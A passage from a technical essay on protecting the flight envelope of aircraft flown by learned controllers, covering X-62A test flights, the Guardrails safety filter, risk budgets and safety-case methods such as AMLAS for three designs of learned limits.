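A safety trip ends the test, which is a drawback if the controller has to work close to a limit. Singletary and colleagues built a filter, called Guardrails, that gradually takes over instead. It predicts what would happen if the aircraft began a backup manoeuvre now, in this case a level turn through 180°, and finds the smallest margin *h* from any limit during that manoeuvre. It then mixes the two commands:

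*u* = (1 − *λ*)*u*<sub>pilot</sub> + *λu*<sub>backup</sub>, with *λ* = e<sup>−*βh*</sup>

The constant *β* sets how early the filter acts. When *h* reaches zero, *λ* is 1 and the backup has full control.

Suppose *β* is 0.01 per foot, the pilot asks for 3 g, and the backup command is 1 g. The aircraft gets 2.9 g when the margin is 300 feet and 2 g when it is 70 feet. Unlike the quadratic programs in other filters, this calculation needs no optimisation and no slopes of the safety function, so it is practical for a model with eight state variables.

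The team flew the filter five times in September 2024. A human pilot tried to break limits on load factor, altitude and position, and the team counts all 14 tests as successes. In one test, the filter kept the aircraft between 18,700 and 22,700 feet while the pilot tried to climb above and then dive below that range.

In the load-factor test, the filter simply kept the command between the limits of 0.2 and 4 g. The measured load factor still went past those limits by fractions of a g. Singletary and colleagues attribute this to the delay between command and response, but in their model the load factor approaches the command without passing it, so such a delay would not cause an overshoot. The real aircraft must have responded in a way the model leaves out. If 4 g had been a structural limit, engineers would have had to set the cap lower.

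The model also treats the aircraft as a point with no angle of attack or sideslip, so it can't represent a stall. The flights are good evidence that such a filter can hold a fighter within limits on height and, approximately, load factor, but they did not test it at the envelope's aerodynamic limits or with a learned controller giving the commands.

### More recent flights

Learned controllers flew the X-62A again in autumn 2025, in a project called Have Remy. Lockheed Martin and students from the Test Pilot School used randomly varied simulations to train the controllers to evade missiles. Aerospace America reports about six flights with at least five controllers. The missiles in these flights were simulated, and the crew took over when the controller had dodged the missile, been hit or exceeded the safety parameters.

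On one flight, the controller banked right and pushed to turn left, where a pilot would have banked left and pulled. This produced negative g and lifted the crew in their seats. The report does not say that this broke a limit, so it may have been a permitted manoeuvre that nobody had thought to rule out. The participants concluded that the training method had carried over from simulation to flight, but did not report how often a controller exceeded its safety parameters.

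In April 2026 the Test Pilot School had a learned controller use live infrared data to intercept an aircraft. *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* (Kohler, 2026) also describes a test of improved rules meant to stop autonomous aircraft from breaking limits set by their users. The Air Force's account does not give the number of attempted violations or the number the rules prevented.

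### What the published counts can support

| Flights of the X-62A | Number | Published record of interventions |
|---|---|---|
| First learned controllers, 1–16 December 2022 | 12 | No count |
| ACE, December 2022 to September 2023 | 21 | Pilots never had to take control; no count of automatic trips |
| ACE dogfights, September 2023 | Not stated separately | Pilots never used the safety switch; no count of automatic trips |
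| Guardrails with a human pilot, September 2024 | 5 | All 14 tests passed; load factor went past its limits by fractions of a g |
| Have Remy, autumn 2025 | About 6 | No count |

The sources disagree about the 21 flights. Defense One reports 21 as the total up to September 2023, while Air & Space Forces Magazine says all 21 took place before the dogfights began.

The more serious gap is in the third column. Even if a pilot never takes control, an automatic trip may hand it over. Gray told The Air Current that after a trip "things still look like they're going bad initially", so crews have clearly experienced trips on this aircraft, though he did not say on which flights. Flying's *DARPA Achieves Major Breakthrough with AI-Controlled Aircraft* reports that the software kept to all the training rules, but that remains the programme's own claim without a count of trips and of the occasions when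 a rule mattered.

Even 21 flights without an intervention would be consistent with a true intervention rate as high as 14% of flights, because *n* trials without a failure only put the rate below about 3/*n*. Lockheed Martin's *VISTA X-62 Advancing Autonomy, Changing the Face of Air Power* (2023) reports more than 17 hours of flight under AI control. If nothing went wrong in that time, it would show only that failures happen less than about once every six hours. Both limits are too optimistic for any single version of the software, because several developers' software shared the flights and engineers kept changing it.

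Routine service would also be harder than the tests. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that the X-62A had not dealt with real sensors, contested environments or uncooperative opponents. The infrared test has since begun to address the lack of real sensors. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022), a safety analysis for flying a neural network as a wingman, by its own account covers only part of what an operational system would need. The project's engineers planned and simulated every flight in advance, and a safety pilot was to be ready to take over at any time.

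A count of trips per hour would make the flights much more useful. If a controller causes a trip every 2 hours, and the trip system fails to save the aircraft once in 10,000 trips, the aircraft would last 20,000 hours on average. With the same safety system, a controller that causes a trip every 200 hours would give an average of 2 million hours.

### When there is no crew on board

When an aircraft has no crew, a crash mainly endangers people on the ground and in nearby aircraft. Under Edition C of the US handbook, the risk of losing aircrew may not apply to an uncrewed aircraft, but engineers must still consider risks to other people, property and the environment. For uncrewed aircraft outside full certification, the British authority bases its level of scrutiny on the risk to the lives of people outside the aircraft, the aircraft's technology and its intended use.

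Restrictions on where the aircraft flies can then provide much of the safety that an airliner gets from reliability. Suppose an uncrewed aircraft crashes once every 10,000 hours. If one crash in 20 over a populated area kills someone, there will be a fatal accident every 200,000 hours on average. Over a test range where only one crash in 10,000 kills someone, there will be one every 100 million hours. The aircraft is equally likely to leave its envelope in both places, so a good safety record on a range is weak evidence that it can fly safely near a town. An empty range also does not protect the pilots of crewed fighters, and the Air Force intends to fly these aircraft alongside them.

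An uncrewed aircraft may have a larger flight envelope because it could use load factors that would make a pilot lose consciousness. But it has no safety pilot. On the X-62A, the safety trips only had to stabilise the aircraft and hand control to the safety pilot. Without a pilot, the backup has to keep flying until the learned controller can safely resume, or land the aircraft itself.

The British notice suggests manual overrides and "kill switches" for systems that are not fully assured. A remote operator may react too late to prevent a stall, and stopping the engine only lets the operator choose roughly where the aircraft comes down. These measures can protect people on the ground if the aircraft comes down on empty land, but they are a poor substitute for envelope protection that acts in time.

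### When staying inside the envelope is dangerous

In peacetime, a false restriction usually costs some manoeuvrability. In combat it can cost the aircraft. Suppose a missile has a 30% chance of hitting an aircraft that stays within its limits. A harder turn would cut this to 20% but carries a 1% chance of losing control. The total chance of a loss in the harder turn is

0.01 + 0.99 × 0.20 = 20.8%

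so a protection law that prevents the turn makes the aircraft less safe. On a training flight, the same turn has the same 1% risk and no benefit.

This is an argument for a separate set of combat limits, as is Singletary's objection to overly cautious safety trips, but it doesn't justify removing the limits. A turn that stalls the wing may make the aircraft an easier target, and the 1% in the example is useful only if engineers have measured it. They would have the least evidence for the conditions that combat limits allow, because crews and ranges keep training flights away from those conditions.

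Either the learned controller or a person also has to switch the aircraft to its combat limits. If the controller does it, a false missile warning could loosen the protection in ordinary flight, much as false angle-of-attack readings have triggered that protection. A person might still have the aircraft under its peacetime limits when a missile appears. An operator could select the combat limits before the aircraft enters a dangerous area, which avoids a last-second choice but exposes the aircraft to the extra risk of looser limits while it is there.

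## What would a safety case for a learned envelope have to show?

A safety case for a learned envelope would have to show that the aircraft stays acceptably safe even when the network is wrong. How much it has to prove about the network depends on what the network can change. If conventional limits surround a learned controller, most of the evidence concerns those limits. If a learned boundary can move the limits outwards, the safety case needs evidence about the network itself, which is much harder to obtain.

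### Claims, evidence and doubts

A safety case is an argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. The British nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965, after the Windscale reactor fire of 1957 (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025, *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*). The regulator set the goal, and the developer had to argue that the system met it. The UK Military Aviation Authority accepts this kind of argument for a neural network when no suitable standard exists.

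*Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) traces the structure of safety arguments to the philosopher Stephen Toulmin. Suppose engineers claim that a safety filter keeps the angle of attack below 15°. Their evidence is 10,000 simulated pull-ups in which the angle never exceeded 14.6°. The argument also needs a reason why the evidence supports the claim, which Toulmin called the warrant. In this example, the warrant is that the simulator behaves like the aircraft.

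A doubt can be about the claim or the warrant. A flight recording that shows 15.4° would rebut the claim. An error in the simulator's lift figures, like the one in van Hamersveld's first measurement, would undercut the argument. The claim might still be true, but the 10,000 simulations would no longer be a reason to believe it.

Hawkins advises engineers to separate the argument about hazards from the argument about how far to trust the evidence, because a case that mixes them becomes long and hard to follow. He adds a third argument for operation. For example, a filter's proof may hold only if the angle-of-attack vanes work, and that assumption would have failed on the XL Airways A320 after a workshop rinsed the aircraft without covering its sensors.

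### From Kurd and Kelly to AMLAS

In 2003 Kurd and Kelly, in *Establishing Safety Criteria for Artificial Neural Networks*, set out what a safety case would have to show about a network. Safety-critical systems then used neural networks mostly to give advice, because nobody had produced a convincing argument for more. Kurd and Kelly, of the University of York, proposed four criteria:

- The network's outputs match the intended function, or a safe part of it.
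- Its behaviour is predictable and repeatable, and further learning does not spoil what it already does correctly.
- It tolerates faults in its inputs.
- It does not produce hazardous outputs.

They suggested meeting the last criterion with bounds or monitors on the output, much like the filters in run-time assurance. They thought testing was not enough to meet the first, and wanted engineers to analyse the network's internal structure. They also suggested that a network might learn during development but not in service, though this would reduce its performance somewhat.

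Under their criterion, an input is faulty only if it lies outside a specified set, so a sensor stuck at an ordinary value can go undetected. The angle-of-attack vanes on the XL Airways A320 froze at about 4°, an ordinary angle, so a network could meet the criterion and still fail to protect that aircraft.

Kurd and Kelly later designed networks that engineers could analyse. The network in *Using Safety Critical Artificial Neural Networks in Gas Turbine Aero-Engine Control* (Kurd and Kelly, 2005) stores its knowledge as fuzzy rules, whose conditions can be partly true. *Using fuzzy self-organising maps for safety critical systems* (Kurd and Kelly, 2007) describes another network of this type, designed to allow analytical arguments for certification.

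Later work at York accepted networks that nobody can read, and relied more on how engineers develop and test them. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, divide the work into six stages. For a learned angle-of-attack boundary, they might look like this:

1. Decide which of the aircraft's safety requirements depend on the network, such as preventing a stall.
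2. Turn each one into something measurable. For example, the learned limit must never be more than 0.5° above the true stalling angle.
3. Show that the data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced.
4. Train the network and test it internally.
5. Have a separate team verify it, using data that the developers did not use.
6. Install it, test it as part of the aircraft and monitor it in service.

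Each stage of AMLAS produces part of the safety argument and the evidence for it. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), which applies AMLAS to emergency braking in a car, counts 34 such items in all.

AMLAS covers only the learned component and assumes that the requirements it receives from the rest of the system are right. If a network had done the job of MCAS, engineers following AMLAS could have started from the wrong severity rating and still met every requirement. The BIG argument therefore places AMLAS inside a safety argument for the whole system, which sits inside an ethical argument about who bears the risk.

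EASA and Daedalean, a Swiss flight software company, worked on the same problem for aviation between 2020 and 2021, using the example of a network that finds other aircraft in camera pictures. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) describes a W-shaped process. Conventional development follows a V, with requirements and design down one side and the matching tests up the other. The W adds a middle section for preparing data, training the network and checking the result before engineers install it.

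In their report, EASA and Daedalean stress two requirements that a safety case could easily miss. Any guarantee about the trained network must still hold when the network runs on the aircraft's computer. A guarantee about unseen data holds only if those data resemble the training data, so something on the aircraft has to check that they do.

It also warns against comparing several networks on the final test data without careful control. Suppose engineers train 20 networks that are each wrong in 1% of states, test each on a separate random sample of 1,000 states, and keep the one with the best score. That network's measured error rate will typically be only about 0.5%.

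AMLAS was designed mainly for networks that learn from labelled examples. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) extends it to controllers that learn from rewards. These controllers have no fixed set of examples, so engineers write plans for training, internal testing and verification instead, and the developers don't see the verification plan.

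The worked example is a simulated wheeled vehicle that has to reach a goal. It should succeed at least 60% of the time, spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones, and hit an obstacle in no more than 10% of runs. In 1,000 internal trials, it succeeded 60.2% of the time, spent an average of 15.9 steps in unsafe zones, and hit the obstacle in 7.6% of runs. The verification team's 500 random trials gave similar results. But when the team ran 250 more trials with the vehicle starting close to the obstacle, its success rate fell to 57.6% and its average time in unsafe zones rose to 23.5 steps.

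The targeted trials are a good argument for independent testing. The example also shows how a safety case can claim too much. With 1,000 trials, a measured rate of 60.2% is compatible with a true rate from about 57% to 63%. An average of 15.9 steps does not show that every run stayed under 20. The printed formulas for the formal check also swap the codes for reaching the goal and hitting the obstacle. Read literally, they require a crash at least 60% of the time. The reported results suggest this is only a slip in the paper, but a similar slip in a real safety case could make a proof worthless. This is why engineers who follow AMLAS are expected to justify the translation from requirement to formula.

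Paterson, Hawkins and Picardi (2025) report in *Safety assurance of Machine Learning for autonomous systems* that AMLAS has been used in aerospace, healthcare and cars. The Centre for Assuring Autonomy's page *Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* gives three worked examples, none of which involves keeping an aircraft within its envelope: a satellite that detects wildfires, an emergency braking system and a tool that recommends treatment for sepsis.

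### Three designs and what each would have to prove

The safety case for a learned envelope depends mainly on whether the network can move the limits, and in which direction:

| Design | Top claim | Failure that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| A. Fixed conventional limits around a learned controller | The aircraft stays within its flight envelope whatever the network commands | A sensor fault that misleads both the controller and the filter, or a fixed limit that is wrong for the conditions |
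| B. A learned boundary that can tighten the conventional limits but never widen them | The aircraft is no less safe than with the conventional limits alone | A false restriction that blocks an escape manoeuvre |
| C. A learned boundary that can widen the conventional limits | Every state that the network adds to the envelope is safe | A false clearance in the added region |

### Design A: fixed limits around a learned controller

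The case for design A does not have to show that the learned controller flies well. It needs these supporting claims:

- The limits are right for every weight, configuration and amount of ice in which the aircraft may fly. The evidence is flight tests and reachability calculations.
- The filter acts while the backup can still recover the aircraft. Engineers could prove this for every state in which the filter might step in, allowing for delays, and then test it on the aircraft's own computer.
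- A fault in the network cannot disable the filter. This takes separate computers and power supplies, and an analysis of what the two still share.
- Needless interventions are harmless, even near the ground. Engineers can trigger them deliberately, in simulation first and then in flight.
- The controller attempts to leave the envelope no more often than the risk calculation assumes. Engineers can count the attempts.

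A proof of the second claim covers every possible command, so engineers can replace the network without repeating the proof. The X-62A is the closest real example of this design, although its safety trips relied on a human pilot to take over.

### Design B: a learned boundary that can only tighten the limits

In design B, a pilot or conventional autopilot flies, and the protection law uses the lower of the conventional limit and the network's. If the network wrongly puts the limit at 18°, the conventional limit of 15° still applies. A false clearance therefore leaves the aircraft no worse protected than it would be without the network, so this design seems to need very little evidence.

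But a false restriction takes away lift that the crew may need. The example aircraft from the V-n diagram can pull 1.56 g at 75 m/s with a 15° angle-of-attack limit. Suppose it is descending towards a hillside at 10 m/s when the crew pull up as hard as the protection allows. If lift is proportional to angle of attack, and we ignore the time it takes to raise the nose, the aircraft loses 9 m of height before it stops descending. If the network has wrongly lowered the limit to 12°, it loses 20 m, and at 10.5° it loses 54 m. With a limit below 9.6°, it can't hold level flight at that speed.

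A sudden restriction is dangerous without a hillside too. If the aircraft is at 12° when the limit drops to 10°, the protection pushes the nose down, as it did on the Lufthansa A321. The case for design B therefore has to show that:

- the network cannot raise the limit above the conventional one, even after a fault;
- it lowers the limit slowly enough for the crew to respond;
- it leaves enough lift for an escape, or wrongly restricts one only very rarely;
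- the crew can switch it off quickly.

The first claim needs only a simple comparison in conventional software, which engineers can verify thoroughly. The third claim is the difficult one, but engineers can make it easier to show by setting a floor of 12°, below which the network can never lower the limit. They then have to show that 1.25 g is enough for an escape, which depends on the aircraft, not the network. But if ice lowers the stalling angle to 10°, the floor prevents the network from giving full protection.

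Without a floor, engineers have to measure false restrictions during escapes, not across all flying. Suppose the network wrongly restricts the aircraft for 1 in 10,000 hours overall but 1 in 100 hours in ice. If half of all escapes happen in ice, the network will wrongly restrict the aircraft in at least 1 in 200 escapes.

Crews may also come to rely on the learned boundary, as the XL Airways pilots relied on their A320's protection. If the manufacturer tells crews that the network protects them in ice, a false clearance can lead them into a stall they would otherwise have avoided. The claim that the aircraft is "no less safe" then fails, so the safety case must also cover false clearances.

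### Design C: a learned boundary that can widen the limits

Design C is attractive because conventional limits have to allow for bad conditions. If an aircraft stalls at 16° with clean wings but at 13° with ice, a fixed limit might have to be 12°. A network that detected clean wings could raise the limit to 15° and give the crew a quarter more lift. If it missed ice and set the limit at 15°, the protection would let the crew stall the aircraft.

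For the supporting claims, engineers have to show that the network recognises every condition in which the wider limit is unsafe, that its training labels are correct near the stall, and that it does not wrongly classify small unsafe regions as safe. They also have to show that the sensors would detect a change in conditions and that the network would withdraw the wider limit in time. The evidence would include formal proofs, flight tests throughout the added part of the envelope, and tests with ice, damage and faulty sensors.

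Capping the network's limit at, say, 15° does not solve the problem by itself. If engineers can show that 15° is always safe, they can make it the fixed limit and do without the network. Otherwise, the aircraft's safety depends on the network whenever the angle is between 12° and 15°.

Design C is easier to defend if engineers can calculate the correct boundary on the ground but the result is too large for the aircraft's computer, as with the ACAS Xu table. The network would then only have to reproduce the calculated boundary, and a verifier could prove that its limit is never higher than the calculated one. The calculated limit would still depend on the aircraft model and on identifying ice or damage correctly.

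A military aircraft's combat limits also fall under design C if a network selects them during the flight. Limits that an operator selects before a mission are fixed, and engineers can check them in advance.

### A risk budget

A risk budget divides the acceptable accident rate among the possible causes of an accident. Suppose the target for design A is one fatal departure from the envelope in a billion flight hours, and the learned controller issues a command that would take the aircraft outside the envelope once in 1,000 hours. That makes a million such commands in a billion hours, so if every command the filter misses is fatal, the filter may miss only one in a million.

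By the 3/*n* rule, engineers would need about 3 million independent trials without a failure to support that figure with 95% confidence. At 20 trials per flight, this would take 150,000 flights. In simulation, 100 computers running in real time would finish in less than four days if each trial lasts 10 s. The trials would have to cover the states in which the controller actually makes unsafe attempts, and the result would still depend on how well the simulator matches the aircraft.

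The rate of attempts is also uncertain. If engineers count 10 attempts in 10,000 hours, the best estimate is one per 1,000 hours, but the true rate could be as high as 1.7 per 1,000 hours. The filter would then have to be 1.7 times as reliable.

The same calculation works for the other designs, using invented but plausible rates for the events that would expose an error:

| Design | Event | Assumed rate | Failures allowed | Trials needed without a failure |
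|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | The controller tries to leave the envelope | Once in 1,000 hours | 1 in a million | 3 million |
| B | The crew need full lift to escape terrain | Once in a million hours | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
| C | The aircraft enters the region that the network added | Once in 100 hours | 1 in 10 million | 30 million |

Design B needs by far the fewest trials because escapes are rare, while Design C needs the most because the aircraft regularly uses the extra room. Not every false clearance in that region would be fatal, so the requirement might be lower, but engineers would need evidence for that too.

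None of these trials covers a fault that makes the controller and the filter fail together. If a sensor fault did this once in 10 million hours, the accident rate from that fault alone would be 100 times the target, and even an otherwise perfect filter would not lower it.

That figure is realistic. The type of unit that malfunctioned on Qantas 72 had shown the same fault three times in 128 million unit hours. An A330 carries three of these units, so the fault occurred about once every 14 million flight hours, though only one of the three cases caused a pitch-down.

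To meet the target, engineers could split the allowed failure rate equally between filter failures and shared sensor faults. The filter could then fail on at most one attempt in 2 million, which doubles the number of trials needed to 6 million. An independent check on the sensors, such as one based on the lift formula, would have to catch at least 199 of every 200 shared faults. Adding a different kind of sensor could therefore help more than further improving the filter.

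A risk budget is more useful for finding the assumption that matters most than for calculating a single figure for confidence in the whole argument. In this example, that assumption is the rate of shared sensor faults, which no test of the network would reveal. NASA (2016) examined methods for calculating overall confidence and found that they can give implausible results.

### Retraining, monitoring and withdrawal

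Retraining changes the component that the safety case describes. AMLAS requires engineers to repeat its deployment stage for every update. This caution has some support from other industries. MIT's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* lists missing or neglected procedures for managing change among the factors behind major accidents.

How much of the safety case remains valid after the network changes depends on the design. In design A, the proof of the filter still holds because it covers any command, but engineers have to remeasure the rates of unsafe attempts and needless interventions. In design B, they have to look for new false restrictions, including in cases that the old network handled correctly. In design C, they have to repeat nearly all the evidence about the network.

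Hawkins and colleagues suggest a shadow deployment, in which the new component runs on the real system while an established one stays in control. This suits a learned boundary well, because engineers can compare its limits with what the aircraft did. It is less informative for a learned controller, because the controller's commands don't affect the aircraft's motion. The test can therefore miss an oscillation that would build up over several seconds if the controller were flying.

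In service, the filter in design A provides an early warning. Suppose 100 aircraft fly a total of 300,000 hours a year. At one attempt in 1,000 hours, engineers should see about 25 interventions a month. Fewer than one month in 100,000 would have 50 or more by chance, so if engineers see 50, the rate has very likely risen, and they can stop using the network long before an accident occurs.

A filter failure would be even more informative. If the filter fails on one attempt in a million, this fleet should have about one filter failure every 3,300 years. A single failure in the first few years would be strong evidence that the budget is wrong, even if the aircraft recovered.

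Design B is harder to monitor because the same fleet would need to escape terrain only about once every three years. Engineers would have to calculate from ordinary flight recordings what the limit should have been and compare it with the network's. In design C, they could check how much margin was left each time the aircraft entered the added region. A falling margin would be a warning, but they could not expect to see an error that happens only once in 10 million entries.

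The manufacturer and operator should agree in advance when to withdraw the network, because it is tempting to explain away a bad result once aircraft are in service. For these designs, reasonable conditions would include:

- more interventions than the budget allows, by a margin that chance is unlikely to explain;
- any flight in which the filter acted too late or not at all;
- a shared sensor fault that the independent check missed;
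- a change that takes the aircraft outside the operational design domain, such as a new type of vane;
- a false restriction that reduced the lift available in an escape.

Withdrawal has to be safe too. Design B returns to its conventional limits, while design A needs another controller or a pilot. Design C needs more care because the protection will push the nose down if the aircraft is at 14° when the limit falls from 15° to 12°. The change should therefore wait until the angle is low or the aircraft is on the ground, unless staying at the wider limit is more dangerous.

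### Do safety cases invite confirmation bias?

Engineers who set out to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that supports them and overlook evidence that does not. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT and the best-known critic of safety cases, raises this objection in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) cites research indicating that a safety case free of this bias is extremely difficult or even impossible to produce.

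The loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod over Afghanistan in 2006 is the standard example of a failed safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the review, wrote that the aircraft's safety case "was riddled with errors" and "missed the key dangers." Critics take this as evidence against safety cases, while supporters point out that he also thought a properly prepared one would have saved the aircraft. His review shows that a bad safety case can be dangerous, but a single accident cannot show how often good ones prevent accidents.

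Habli, Alexander and Hawkins conceded in 2020 that the objection about confirmation bias was credible, but replied that critics could ask the same questions about any other safety activity. Ladkin (2014) made a similar point in an email to a system safety mailing list, asking why the same bias would not affect the engineers who check civil aircraft designs on the regulator's behalf.

These replies show that abandoning safety cases would not remove the bias. Boeing assumed that pilots would respond to MCAS within three seconds, and a certification process that relied on rules and standards did not correct that assumption. But the replies don't show that safety cases work, and Habli, Hawkins and colleagues acknowledge that critics have found no robust evidence that they do.

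Hawkins offers a more practical reply, in which engineers stop after adding each level of the argument and look for reasons it might be false or unsupported, instead of leaving this to a final review. Independent reviewers then examine the case. For a learned envelope, one team could build the case while a second tried to defeat it, using its own simulator and choice of faults. This second team might start design A with two frozen vanes, put design B in a valley in freezing rain, and look for ice that design C's network fails to recognise.

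The vehicle study by Imrie and colleagues gives this approach some support, because 250 deliberately difficult trials exposed a weakness that 1,500 random ones had missed. But it was only one small simulation, and the researchers designed both sets of tests. A team that chooses its own tests can also miss a danger nobody has imagined, as Airbus's reviewers missed the spikes that later affected Qantas 72.
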